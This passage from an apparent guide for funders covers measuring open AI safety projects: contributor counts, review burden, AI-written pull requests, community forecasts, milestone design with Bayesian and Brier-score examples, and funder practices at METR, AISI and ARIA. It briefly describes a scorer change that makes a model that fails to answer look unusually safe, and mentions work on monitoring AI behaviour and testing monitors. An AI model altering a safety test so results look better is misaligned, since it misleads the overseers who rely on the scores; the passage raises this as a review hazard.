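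Gote, Scholtes and colleagues later sampled 201 projects across the whole range of team sizes, from 2 to 1,711 people, and compared eight measures of output. When they held the pattern of collaboration constant, doubling the team was associated with 22–30% less output per person, though total output would still rise by 40–56%. Hoess and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten projects with four different tools and found the decline in output per person every time.

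The evidence that output per person declines as teams grow is fairly strong for large teams, but weaker for teams of about a dozen, the size of many open safety projects. On two of the eight measures, output per person appeared to peak at 7 or 19 members, but the peak vanished once Gote and colleagues accounted for how people worked together. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output, so it would not help much in predicting how a particular project will do.

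These studies all measure the amount of code or the number of changes to it. A team that spends a month removing flawed questions from a safety test may write almost no code and still improve the test a lot.

### The cost of reviewing contributions

Somebody has to read every proposed change. Suppose that a good outside proposal saves the maintainers *h* hours of work, that a review takes *r* hours, and that a fraction *q* of the proposals are good. The average gain per proposal is

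*qh* − *r*.

If a good change saves four hours and each review takes one hour, outside proposals save time only when more than a quarter of them are good. If 12 proposals arrive each week and the four reviewers in the invented project can handle only 10, a backlog of about 100 will build up within a year.

Safety tests are particularly hard to review because a subtle error can change the result without breaking the program. For example, a contributor might stop a scorer from crashing by making it treat an empty answer as a refusal. The code would run and pass the automatic checks, but a model that often fails to answer would look unusually safe. Only a reviewer who understands what the test measures would be likely to notice. AuditBench had a bug in its training data that even its specialist team found only after publishing results.

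Ten new contributors may help a project less than one new reviewer would, especially if they are programmers with little experience testing AI. They can still do useful work on documentation or installation, where mistakes are easier to see.

### AI-generated contributions

AI has made code changes much easier to write, but maintainers still have to check them. In 2025 Li, Zhang and Hassan collected more than 456,000 pull requests that five AI coding agents had made on GitHub. Maintainers accepted these less often than pull requests from people, and the code tended to be simpler. One developer submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years.

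Some maintainers have responded by limiting or discouraging outside contributions. In January 2026, the drawing library tldraw began automatically closing outside pull requests. At the end of that month, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because its small team was spending too much time on worthless AI-written ones. GitHub has since let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. A project that uses either setting will have few outside contributors, even if it is healthy.

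AI also reduces the time that a good proposal saves. If a maintainer could get the same fix from an agent in an hour, and reviewing a stranger's version also takes an hour, the stranger's version saves no time even if it's good. An outsider may then help more by sending a clear description of a fault, or an unusual case that the test gets wrong, than by sending code, but these might not add to the contributor count.

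Contributor counts are harder to interpret when AI agents do some of the work. An agent's commits may appear under its own name or its user's, so the same work might or might not add a contributor. Gut and Goldman left the influence of bots and AI agents as an open question for research on team size, and most of the data in the dispute predates coding agents.

### Fewer people and more commits at EvalAI

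The counts for EvalAI, an open platform where researchers compare AI systems on shared challenges, are hard to interpret because commits rose while contributors fell. Open Hub, a website that compiles statistics from code histories, recorded 243 commits from 7 contributors in the year to 30 September 2026, compared with 136 commits from 23 contributors the year before. Commits per contributor rose from about 6 to about 35.

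Smaller teams normally produce somewhat more per person. By the estimates of Gote and colleagues, going from 23 people to 7 (about 1.7 halvings) would go with 1.5 to 1.8 times the output per person. Output per person actually rose almost sixfold, so something else must have changed.

Most of the 23 may have done very little. Suppose the same seven people stayed and the 16 who left had made one commit each. The seven would then have made 120 commits in the first year and 243 in the second, so their output only about doubled. A new full-time engineer or a good coding agent could easily account for that. The extra commits could also be small automatic updates.

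EvalAI had an excellent year for commits, but its number of contributors fell sharply. A funder could learn more by asking how many challenges ran on the platform, how many of the seven contributors review each other's code, and who could repair the servers if the lead maintainer were away. If nobody could, the fall in contributors is a serious problem, but if three people could, the project may have lost little.

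### The case for a larger community

The strongest reason to want more maintainers is that some will leave. If a project's only maintainer has a 30% chance of leaving within a year, the project has a 30% chance of ending the year with none. With three such maintainers who decide independently, the chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if a single grant pays all three, the chance of losing them all is at least as high as the chance that the grant ends. Avoiding dependence on a single funder can therefore matter more than adding another maintainer.

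Contributors with different backgrounds also find different faults. A Swahili speaker may notice that a test recognises refusals only in English, a fault that a dozen English-speaking programmers could overlook.

Projects also train people, a benefit that their own figures largely miss. A maintainer might spend three hours helping a student fix a small bug that the maintainer could have fixed alone in 20 minutes. That time is well spent if the student later helps maintain the project. It may also benefit AI safety if the student moves to a different project, though the first project's figures will show only that a contributor left.

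### How Apache judges a community

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, regularly judges communities as young projects enter its Incubator and later graduate or retire. To count as diverse, a project needs at least three legally independent committers (people with permission to change the code), and no single company may be vital to its success. To judge openness, the foundation considers whether people discuss problems respectfully and can settle technical disputes without falling out, as well as the number of contributors.

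After single companies dominated some of its Incubator's projects in the mid-2000s, the Apache Software Foundation paid more attention to community and independence. It prefers new proposals to list a few committers accurately rather than present a long, inflated list. A single key developer or one-sided reviewing suggests that a project is not ready to graduate. The Foundation describes its graduation criteria as indicators to discuss, not a strict test, which leaves room for judgement but would make them awkward to use as a milestone.

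Yin and colleagues tried to forecast which projects would graduate. They had monthly records of who answered whose emails and who worked on the same files in 222 projects, of which 176 had graduated and 46 had retired. They trained a neural network on 80% of the projects, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. With eight months of records, the forecasts were 93% accurate.

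Always predicting graduation would have been right 79% of the time. On a test set of about 44 projects, that rule would have made about nine mistakes, while the network made about three. This is a real improvement, but it is based on a small number of failed projects.

The structure of the community mattered as well as its size. Projects were more likely to graduate if they had fewer, more central committers and a larger, more spread-out group of people in discussions. A count that combines coders and commenters would hide this difference. A project can also still graduate after its community shrinks. Commons RDF, a data library, went from 27 active developers to 11 and then to 4, and its forecast dropped sharply along the way, but it recovered and graduated.

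Apache itself decides which projects graduate, so the network may have partly learned how Apache judges communities. A test on projects outside Apache supports this. In *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*, Ashok, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on Apache projects. Their best one had an F1 score of about 96% on other Apache projects but only 71% on projects from the Eclipse Foundation, another host of open source software. Of the 161 Eclipse projects, 142 had graduated, so always predicting graduation would give an F1 of about 94% for that outcome. If Ashok and colleagues calculated F1 in the same way, their network did worse on Eclipse projects than always predicting graduation would have.

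Networks trained on Apache projects did better on GitHub projects outside any foundation, with an F1 of up to 94%, but that sample had only 21 projects, of which only five had succeeded. Using such a forecast to decide whether to fund a safety project would be rash.

Good guidance may matter too. In a separate study of Incubator mentors, differences between mentors accounted for 45% of the variation in outcomes across 286 projects. Some of that could be chance, since the data included 303 mentors, and the best mentors may choose the most promising projects.

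### The growth of the field

By one estimate, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, compared with 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, and the other 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy.

The estimate adds up the staff of organisations known for this work, so it misses many university researchers who study AI safety under another name. It also includes some people at broader institutes who work on other subjects. One organisation appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. The total is accurate enough to show that the field has grown a lot, but not to measure a change of a few per cent.

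A funder should not read the field's growth as progress by any particular project. The number of technical staff in the field grew by about 21% a year, so a project whose contributors increased at the same rate has only kept pace. A funder also should not assume that a project's loss of contributors harms the field. If half of them left to start their own safety organisations, the field might be better off.

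Headcount is also an input. If 50 newcomers build five nearly identical jailbreak tests, the field has grown by 50 people but gained little more than one test. Headcount is more useful for practical questions, such as whether the field has enough experienced people to review everyone's work.

### Better measures of community

Four measures would tell a funder more than a contributor total. The last column gives their values for the invented project.

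| Measure | How to count it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Active maintainers | People who reviewed and merged other people's changes in the past three months | 3 |
| Work outside the founding team | Share of the past year's accepted changes that the founders did not write | 15% |
| Review time | Median time until a person who has read a proposal replies to it | 9 days |
| Newcomers who stay | Share of one year's new contributors who had another change accepted at least six months after their first | 2 of 10 |

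The count of active maintainers should come with their employers or funders, since three people on one grant are less secure than three on separate grants. It should also note whether each maintainer could publish a new version alone, because a project can give five people merge rights and still depend on one of them for every release.

The outside share of commits can rise just because the founders do less. In the invented project, the two founders made 170 of the 200 commits and everyone else made 30. If the founders made half as many next year and the others made 30 again, the outside share would rise from 15% to 26% while the project slowed down. Reporting the number of outside commits as well as the share would show that outside work had not grown. For a safety test, the maintainers could also count outside reviews and confirmed fault reports, which may be more useful than code.

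A project can easily shorten its review time by sending automatic replies or rejecting proposals unread, so only replies that address the content should count. The calculation must also include proposals that are still waiting. Otherwise a project could answer three easy ones within a day, ignore 20 difficult ones, and report a median of one day. Slow review is sometimes appropriate, particularly for changes to how a test assigns scores, so it makes sense to report those changes separately.

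Low retention is normal in open source. In the projects whose turnover Hoess and colleagues studied, at least 80% of developers at any time had just joined or were about to leave. Small projects also have too few newcomers to measure retention precisely. If two out of ten stay, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%, so a change from two to three the next year means very little. With so few people, a maintainer can write to the eight who left and ask why. Some will have finished what they came to do, but others may have waited two months for a review and given up.

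## Choosing milestones and forecasting them

Stars, downloads and contributor counts all become milestones once someone attaches a threshold and a date. Milestones like these are easy to write, but a team can often reach or miss them without anybody changing their plans. The following procedure starts from the plans instead:

1. **Name the decision** that the project should inform, who will make it, and when.
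2. **Write the chain from output to outcome.** List what has to go right between releasing the work and somebody acting differently because of it.
3. **Pick the weakest link**, meaning the step that people are least sure about.
4. **Choose an observation that would differ if that link held.** It should be much more likely if the link holds than if it fails.
5. **Fix the threshold, date, evidence and judge** before the work starts.
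6. **Say what a miss will change.** If a miss would change nothing, choose another milestone.

*How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* similarly advises researchers to picture an ordinary working day and ask which predictions would be most informative for that work.

### A worked example

Suppose four researchers have a one-year grant to build an open tool for finding hidden behaviours in language models. In January 2028 the funder will decide whether to pay for two more years. It intends to renew if the tool is more likely than not to be useful, meaning that auditors who use it regularly find serious flaws that their usual methods miss. All probabilities in this invented example are assumptions.

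The team writes out the chain and estimates the chance that each link holds, given that the earlier ones do:

| Link | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can install and run the tool | 95% |
| Auditors find more planted behaviours with it than without it | 75% |
| Outside teams try it on models they are responsible for | 85% |
| It regularly exposes serious flaws in those models that the teams had missed | 50% |

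The product is 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.50 ≈ 0.30, so the tool starts with a 30% chance of being useful.

The last link is the weakest, since a tool can do well on planted flaws but add little to a real audit. The team may prefer to promise a release or a good score on AuditBench because it has more control over those. But even if the first two links held, the chance that the tool is useful would rise only to 0.85 × 0.50 = 42.5%, still too low for renewal.

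Two possible milestones for 30 November 2027 are that the tool has 500 GitHub stars and that three outside teams have each used it to find a serious flaw they had missed.

### Milestones as evidence

Let *p* be the prior, the probability that the tool is useful before anyone knows the result. Let *a* be the chance of reaching the milestone if the tool is useful, and *b* the chance if it is not. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability after the team reaches the milestone:

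*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The likelihood ratio, *a*/*b*, measures how strongly the result favours "useful" over "not useful". For a miss, the ratio is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

| | 500 stars | Three teams find missed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the tool is useful (assumed) | 60% | 50% |
| Chance if it is not (assumed) | 40% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of reaching it | 1.5 | 10 |
| Chance that the tool is useful after reaching it | 39% | 81% |
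| Likelihood ratio of missing it | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chance that the tool is useful after missing it | 22% | 18% |

For example, reaching 500 stars raises the probability to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18/0.46 ≈ 39%. The funder would decline to renew at either 39% or 22%, so the star milestone cannot affect its decision. The other milestone can, because reaching it raises the probability well above 50%.

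A miss is weak evidence in both cases. Even a useful tool has a 50% chance of missing the three-team milestone, perhaps because some of the models have no serious flaws or an audit starts late. The chance that the tool is useful and misses anyway is 15% (0.3 × 0.5). The funder could allow for this by deciding beforehand to renew if three teams succeed, stop if none do, and offer a six-month extension if one or two do.

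The likelihood ratio takes no account of how likely the team is to reach a milestone. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a test of how well language models choose informative questions, use the value of information instead. If *q* is the overall chance of reaching the milestone, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities that the tool is useful after a hit and a miss,

value of information = *H*(*p*) − *qH*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)*H*(*p*₀),

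where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). *H* measures uncertainty in bits, and is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty. On this measure the star milestone is worth about 0.02 bits and the three-team milestone 0.19, roughly eight times as much.

A dramatic milestone can be less informative than either. Suppose that a national regulator has a 2% chance of requiring the tool within the year if it is useful, and a 0.05% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 40, but the event is so unlikely that the milestone provides less than 0.01 bits of information on average.

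### Where the probabilities come from

The result depends heavily on *b*, the chance that a useless tool reaches the milestone. If each outside team spends an extra week searching with the tool, some will find new flaws just because they searched for longer. Raising *b* from 5% to 25% would lower the probability after a success from 81% to 46%, so reaching the milestone could no longer justify renewal. Giving a second auditor the same number of hours without the tool would help keep *b* low.

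The team should ask several people, including someone with no stake in the project, to estimate *a* and *b* separately before comparing answers. If they disagree widely about *b*, the milestone probably needs more precise wording.

Two milestones may also provide much of the same evidence. If the project reached both, multiplying their likelihood ratios would raise the probability to about 87%, but that assumes the results are independent once we know whether the tool is useful. In practice, teams that find serious flaws will write about them, and their readers will star the repository, so reaching one milestone makes the other more likely.

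Choosing informative questions is difficult because a milestone can sound relevant and still be uninformative. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts linked intermediate events to a larger question about AI risk in simplified probability networks to generate better forecasting questions. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to write an intermediate question for each of 293 forecasting questions, then measured how far prediction-market prices moved when the answers came out. The best three models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, though newer models may do better.

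### Writing a resolution criterion

"Three outside teams find flaws they had missed" leaves plenty of room for argument. The criterion for the invented project could settle these points:

| Point | Rule | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which teams | Eight teams, named in January, that share no staff with the project | Recruiting friends in November |
| What counts as serious | The top two levels of a severity scale that the funder chooses in January | Counting harmless quirks |
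| What counts as missed | Another auditor spent equal time on the model with the team's usual methods and did not report the flaw | Crediting the tool for extra hours |
| Different flaws | Each flaw counts once, even if several teams find it | Counting one flaw in a popular model three times |
| Evidence | Enough detail for the judges to reproduce the flaw, in confidence if necessary | Relying on testimonials |
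| Judges | Two outside auditors who do not know which method found each flaw, with a third to settle disagreements | Letting the team mark its own work |
| Too few trials | If fewer than three teams run the tool, the milestone counts as missed | Cancelling the question when nobody wants the tool |

Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people often state long-range forecasts too imprecisely for anyone to judge them. Even when the wording is exact, the information needed to judge a forecast can be hard to find later.

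The charity evaluator GiveWell had a related problem with its own grants. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that its cost-effectiveness estimate for a water programme would reach a certain level by April 2023. But that April it had too little new data to update the estimate, so nobody could score the forecast. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) also reports that its staff and grantees are often too optimistic about timelines. A criterion that depends on future analysis should specify who will do the work and what happens if they don't finish.

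A precise criterion can still rely on a source that is wrong. I2SC's *Prediction Markets for Science* (2026), a research group's blog post, describes a bet on the Polymarket exchange that depended on a public map of the war in Ukraine. An unauthorised edit to the map showed a sudden Russian advance, and a few bettors made a 33,000% return. The rules for a safety milestone should let the judge ignore an obvious error and consult a second source.

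AI can do some of the routine checking. Dai and colleagues used a language model to decide whether events had happened and when, and its answers agreed with human checks 92.6% of the time. That may be good enough for sorting through hundreds of simple questions, but a person should still check any result that decides a grant.

### Meeting the wording and missing the purpose

In 1984, a book by a computer program called Racter was published. Anyone whose milestone was the first book written by a computer could have counted it as reached, although the text was mostly amusing nonsense and was little evidence of whether computers could write well.

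The team in the example could do something similar without breaking any rules. It might invite eight teams whose usual methods are poor, so that almost any tool would reveal new flaws. The flaws would be real, but a competent auditor would have found them without the tool.

More rules can prevent some of this, but the criterion may grow to five pages and still miss a case. A simpler safeguard is to state the criterion's purpose in one sentence above it: "We want to know whether the tool helps competent auditors find serious flaws that they would otherwise miss." The judges can then decide separately whether the project met the criterion as worded and whether it achieved the purpose. The first answer settles the forecasts, and the funder should give more weight to the second when deciding whether to renew funding.

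### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A team that promises a result has a reason to choose an easy one. Asking the team for a probability instead lets it propose a harder milestone and admit that it may fail. A forecast such as "40% by 30 November" also shows how much the team expects to learn.

The Brier score measures how close the probabilities were to what happened:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

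where *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability of event *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that the team made three forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can install the tool by April | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| It beats chat alone on AuditBench by July | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Three teams find missed flaws by 30 November | 40% | No | 0.16 |

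The average is about 0.087. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the team did well, but three forecasts are far too few to establish its skill.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, has scored many more. Its staff may add predictions to a grant write-up, each with a confidence level, an event, a date, and a score filled in later. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 as true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports an average Brier score of 0.217.

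This score has three components:

0.217 ≈ 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

The 0.004 is the calibration error, which is small because events happened about as often as staff predicted. The 0.037 is what forecasters call "resolution" (unrelated to a resolution criterion), which measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. The maximum resolution here was 0.250, so staff had a good idea of how often grants succeed in general, but much less idea of which ones would. Most forecasts took only seconds or minutes, and staff might have done better with more time.

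The same person usually wrote and scored a prediction, which could have inflated the results. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and there is no reason to think they resemble the scored ones. A project can avoid the first problem by appointing a separate judge at the start, and the second by scoring every forecast on its due date.

Some people doubt that forecasting is worth the money. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on it, and argues that they should have seen concrete gains by now. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The criticism is mainly about platforms and tournaments, which cost far more than adding a few probabilities to a grant. Coefficient Giving says its own grantmakers often predict the results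 of grants to test their judgement. Still, good calibration does not show that the forecasts led to better grants.

### Accurate forecasts of uninformative counts

Suppose that the invented tool has 480 stars on 1 November and gains about ten a week. A forecaster gives a 97% chance that it will reach 500 by the end of the month. It does, so the forecast's squared error is 0.0009. If a useful tool had a 98% chance of reaching 500 stars and a useless one had a 96.6% chance, this result raises the probability that the tool is useful from 30% to 30.3%.

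The three-team milestone has an overall chance of 18.5%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.185 × 0.815 ≈ 0.15 on questions with that probability, so someone who wanted a good score would always choose the star question instead. Brier scores are therefore useful for comparing forecasters only if they answered the same questions, and a low score is not evidence that the questions were worth asking.

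In 2025 Geodesic, an AI safety start-up, used forecasts of easily counted results to choose research projects for a training programme. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes prediction markets on whether each project, if chosen, would meet these criteria:

- It produces a post on the forum LessWrong within six months that gains at least 50 upvotes in a month.
- The post gains at least 150 upvotes in a month.
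- It produces a paper on arXiv within nine months.
- One of the three main machine learning conferences accepts the paper within six months of its posting.
- The paper receives at least ten citations within a year of its posting.

Geodesic planned to average the probabilities and choose the best project from each of three groups. Unlike many grant milestones, these criteria are public and fairly precise. But the announcement gave the closing date as "Monday the 12th of October", which was a Sunday in 2025, and one rule referred to a sixth outcome when the list had only five.

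Averaging could also have favoured the wrong project, because the probabilities for the conference and citation questions were conditional on the team producing a paper. Suppose project A has a 90% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 40% chance of acceptance and a 40% chance of ten citations. Project B has a 40% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 70% chance of each. B has a higher average across the three questions (60% against 57%), but A is more likely to end up with an accepted paper (36% against 28%).

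A reader worried that using upvotes this way would encourage people to game them. Geodesic replied that the researchers gained nothing extra from upvotes and that the experiment was small, but agreed that widespread use could harm the forum. Even if nobody cheats, upvotes may still favor catchy ideas over useful ones, which is partly why Geodesic used several measures.

### Panels of experts

Some results are too complicated to measure with a count. Under a 2022 proposal, 15 recognised AI safety experts would judge a possible solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. They would estimate the chance that the solution would lead very advanced AI to increase human flourishing if released in the next five years, assuming no malicious use. The solution would pass if the average estimate exceeded a set threshold, such as 75%, 85% or 95%. The proposal presents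 this test as one measure among many.

Unlike a star count, the panel addresses the real goal directly, but its verdict is still an opinion about the future. A forecaster who knew the experts well could predict their vote perfectly without knowing whether the solution would work.

An average can also hide an important disagreement. If 12 experts say 95% and three say 15%, the average is 79%, and the solution passes the 75% threshold even though the three may have noticed a fatal flaw. A panel should publish the individual estimates with reasons and let the dissenters try to persuade the others before a second vote.

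Fifteen experts may also be much less informative than they seem, because they read the same papers and know each other. If every expert's error has the same variance and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, *n* experts are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 15 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 15/8, or fewer than two. Adding another 15 similar experts would barely help, while adding two people from a different field might.

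Panels are more reliable when they judge something that has already happened. An expert can reproduce a flaw and decide whether it is serious in an afternoon. Open Philanthropy's staff have made forecasts that depend on a later expert judgment, such as giving a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. These forecasts take little effort, but forecasters should name the expert and define "very good".

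### How METR and public funders set targets

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, publishes updates for donors. Its *Progress Report* (2025) covers September to November and gives goals for assessing risk, measuring capabilities and monitoring AI behaviour. One goal is to regularly assess whether the AI industry is at significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. The report includes some general plans for 2026, but no dated targets or probabilities for the main goals. Donors can see that METR did a lot of work, but they can't tell whether it was ahead of schedule or behind.

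The update reports that a study of how AI affects software developers had about 40 participants, up from 16 in the original, and had tracked about 300 tasks, up from 246. These figures are useful, but they describe only the size of the study. A more informative milestone would set a date for publishing the estimated effect and specify how precise the estimate must be. The update's best evidence of usefulness is that the UK AI Security Institute had already used METR's dataset of problematic AI behaviour to test monitors.

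METR had good reasons to stay flexible. It evaluated one OpenAI model before the model's release in November, and OpenAI sets its own release dates. An organisation that does this kind of work could set firm targets for its long studies and leave part of its budget free for urgent requests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets stricter terms for the research it funds. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round of its international fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Applicants had up to 500 words to describe their deliverables and timeline, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The fund normally pays teams monthly in arrears, after they submit a report based on their milestones. AISI's *How to apply* says the fund's staff will check each final report to see whether the project achieved all the agreed outcomes.

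AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists research papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes as acceptable deliverables. If a team cannot finish, a formal review follows, and the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back unless there are valid reasons. A team needs something to report every month, but outside auditors may take most of a year to show whether a tool helps. Monthly milestones are therefore better suited to checking that work is under way. The funder could set a separate milestone for usefulness and not tie payments to it.

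The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, asked applicants for more. Its call for a single £18 million award, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), concerned AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Applicants had to propose technical milestones and quantitative metrics, measure a baseline with existing tools, and predict how the metrics would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI.

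That last requirement helps separate a team's contribution from progress that would have happened anyway. Suppose that existing tools complete 20% of a set of proofs, general AI progress should raise this to 60%, and the team predicts 70%. The team then expects to contribute only ten of the 50 percentage points gained. If general progress is faster than expected, the team could pass its target by reaching 75% and still add nothing, because ordinary tools have reached 80%. The team should therefore rerun the baseline with the tools available at the end of the project.

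ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, and many of the capabilities the winning team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon by default. ARIA stopped the selection and put more effort into an open toolkit for mathematical assurance. This must have frustrated the applicants, who had been asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages, but spending two years on milestones based on the old forecast could have been far more wasteful.

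### The dispute over exploratory research

Milestones help to stop funders from supporting a project for years because its staff always expect to succeed soon. They also guard against funders' own excessive optimism. For example, a milestone that required an early comparison with linear probes might have exposed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders sooner.

The opposing argument is that researchers who must promise results will propose work with predictable results. Suppose that one project has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 1, and another has a 10% chance of producing a benefit of 20. A funder who renews only projects that reach their milestones will usually keep the first and drop the second, even though the second had the higher expected benefit (2, compared with 0.9). With 20 independent projects of the second kind, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, so a funder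 should judge them as a group.

Countable milestones also favor work whose results can be promised in advance, such as 500 test cases, over conceptual work that might produce a new way of thinking about deception. Ngo's objection that nobody can score a major advance beforehand is strongest for conceptual work.

Funders do support some exploratory research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research with about $40 million to spend, invited new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent systems but warned that they would face a high bar. It also marked some quite speculative work as a favourite, such as estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. The high bar may reflect the difficulty of telling promising moonshots from hopeless ones more than a dislike of risk.

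**Staged funding** limits the cost of failure. Suppose an idea costs £400,000 to pursue and has a 10% chance of success. The funder first spends £60,000 on a test that a good idea passes 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, then spends the remaining £340,000 only if the idea passes. The chance of passing is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%. The expected cost falls to £60,000 + 0.27 × £340,000 ≈ £152,000, while the chance of success falls only from 10% to 9%. For the same money, the funder could try more than twice as many ideas.

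This works only if a cheap early test exists. A new theory may produce nothing testable for two years, and a funder who insists on an early result will get a rushed one. Short stages also make hiring harder. ARIA used stages for its £18 million award, paying up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. When it cancelled the award, it had committed only a small part of the money.

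**Milestones for learning** credit a team for finding an answer, whether or not its method works. At an early stage, the team in the worked example might promise: "By June we will test the method on behaviours planted in three different ways and publish the results. If it works on only one kind, we will stop developing it." ARIA's call was somewhat similar, since it encouraged applicants to list many hypotheses and expect to drop most of them.

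A careless team could meet a learning milestone with an experiment too small to be conclusive. An outsider should therefore review the design before the work starts and confirm that a negative result would be convincing. The team should also say what result would make it stop, because researchers can usually find a reason to try one more version.

**Expert review** suits work that has no obvious test. A specialist can recognise that a failed proof exposed an important obstacle, or that a team has spent six months restating a known problem. AISI assigns each project a research sponsor, and monitoring typically includes monthly calls, so plans can change as the work develops. But a sponsor who helped to shape a proposal may become attached to it. AISI keeps sponsors off the panel that chooses projects, and a funder could also keep them out of renewal decisions.

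Experts also tend to agree on what looks promising, so averaging their scores can eliminate the most unusual ideas. A funder could let each reviewer award one project a small first-stage grant over the other reviewers' objections. The reviewer would write down what they expect the team to learn in the first six months and how likely that is. Over several years, the funder would find out which reviewers are good at spotting good ideas that their colleagues dismiss.
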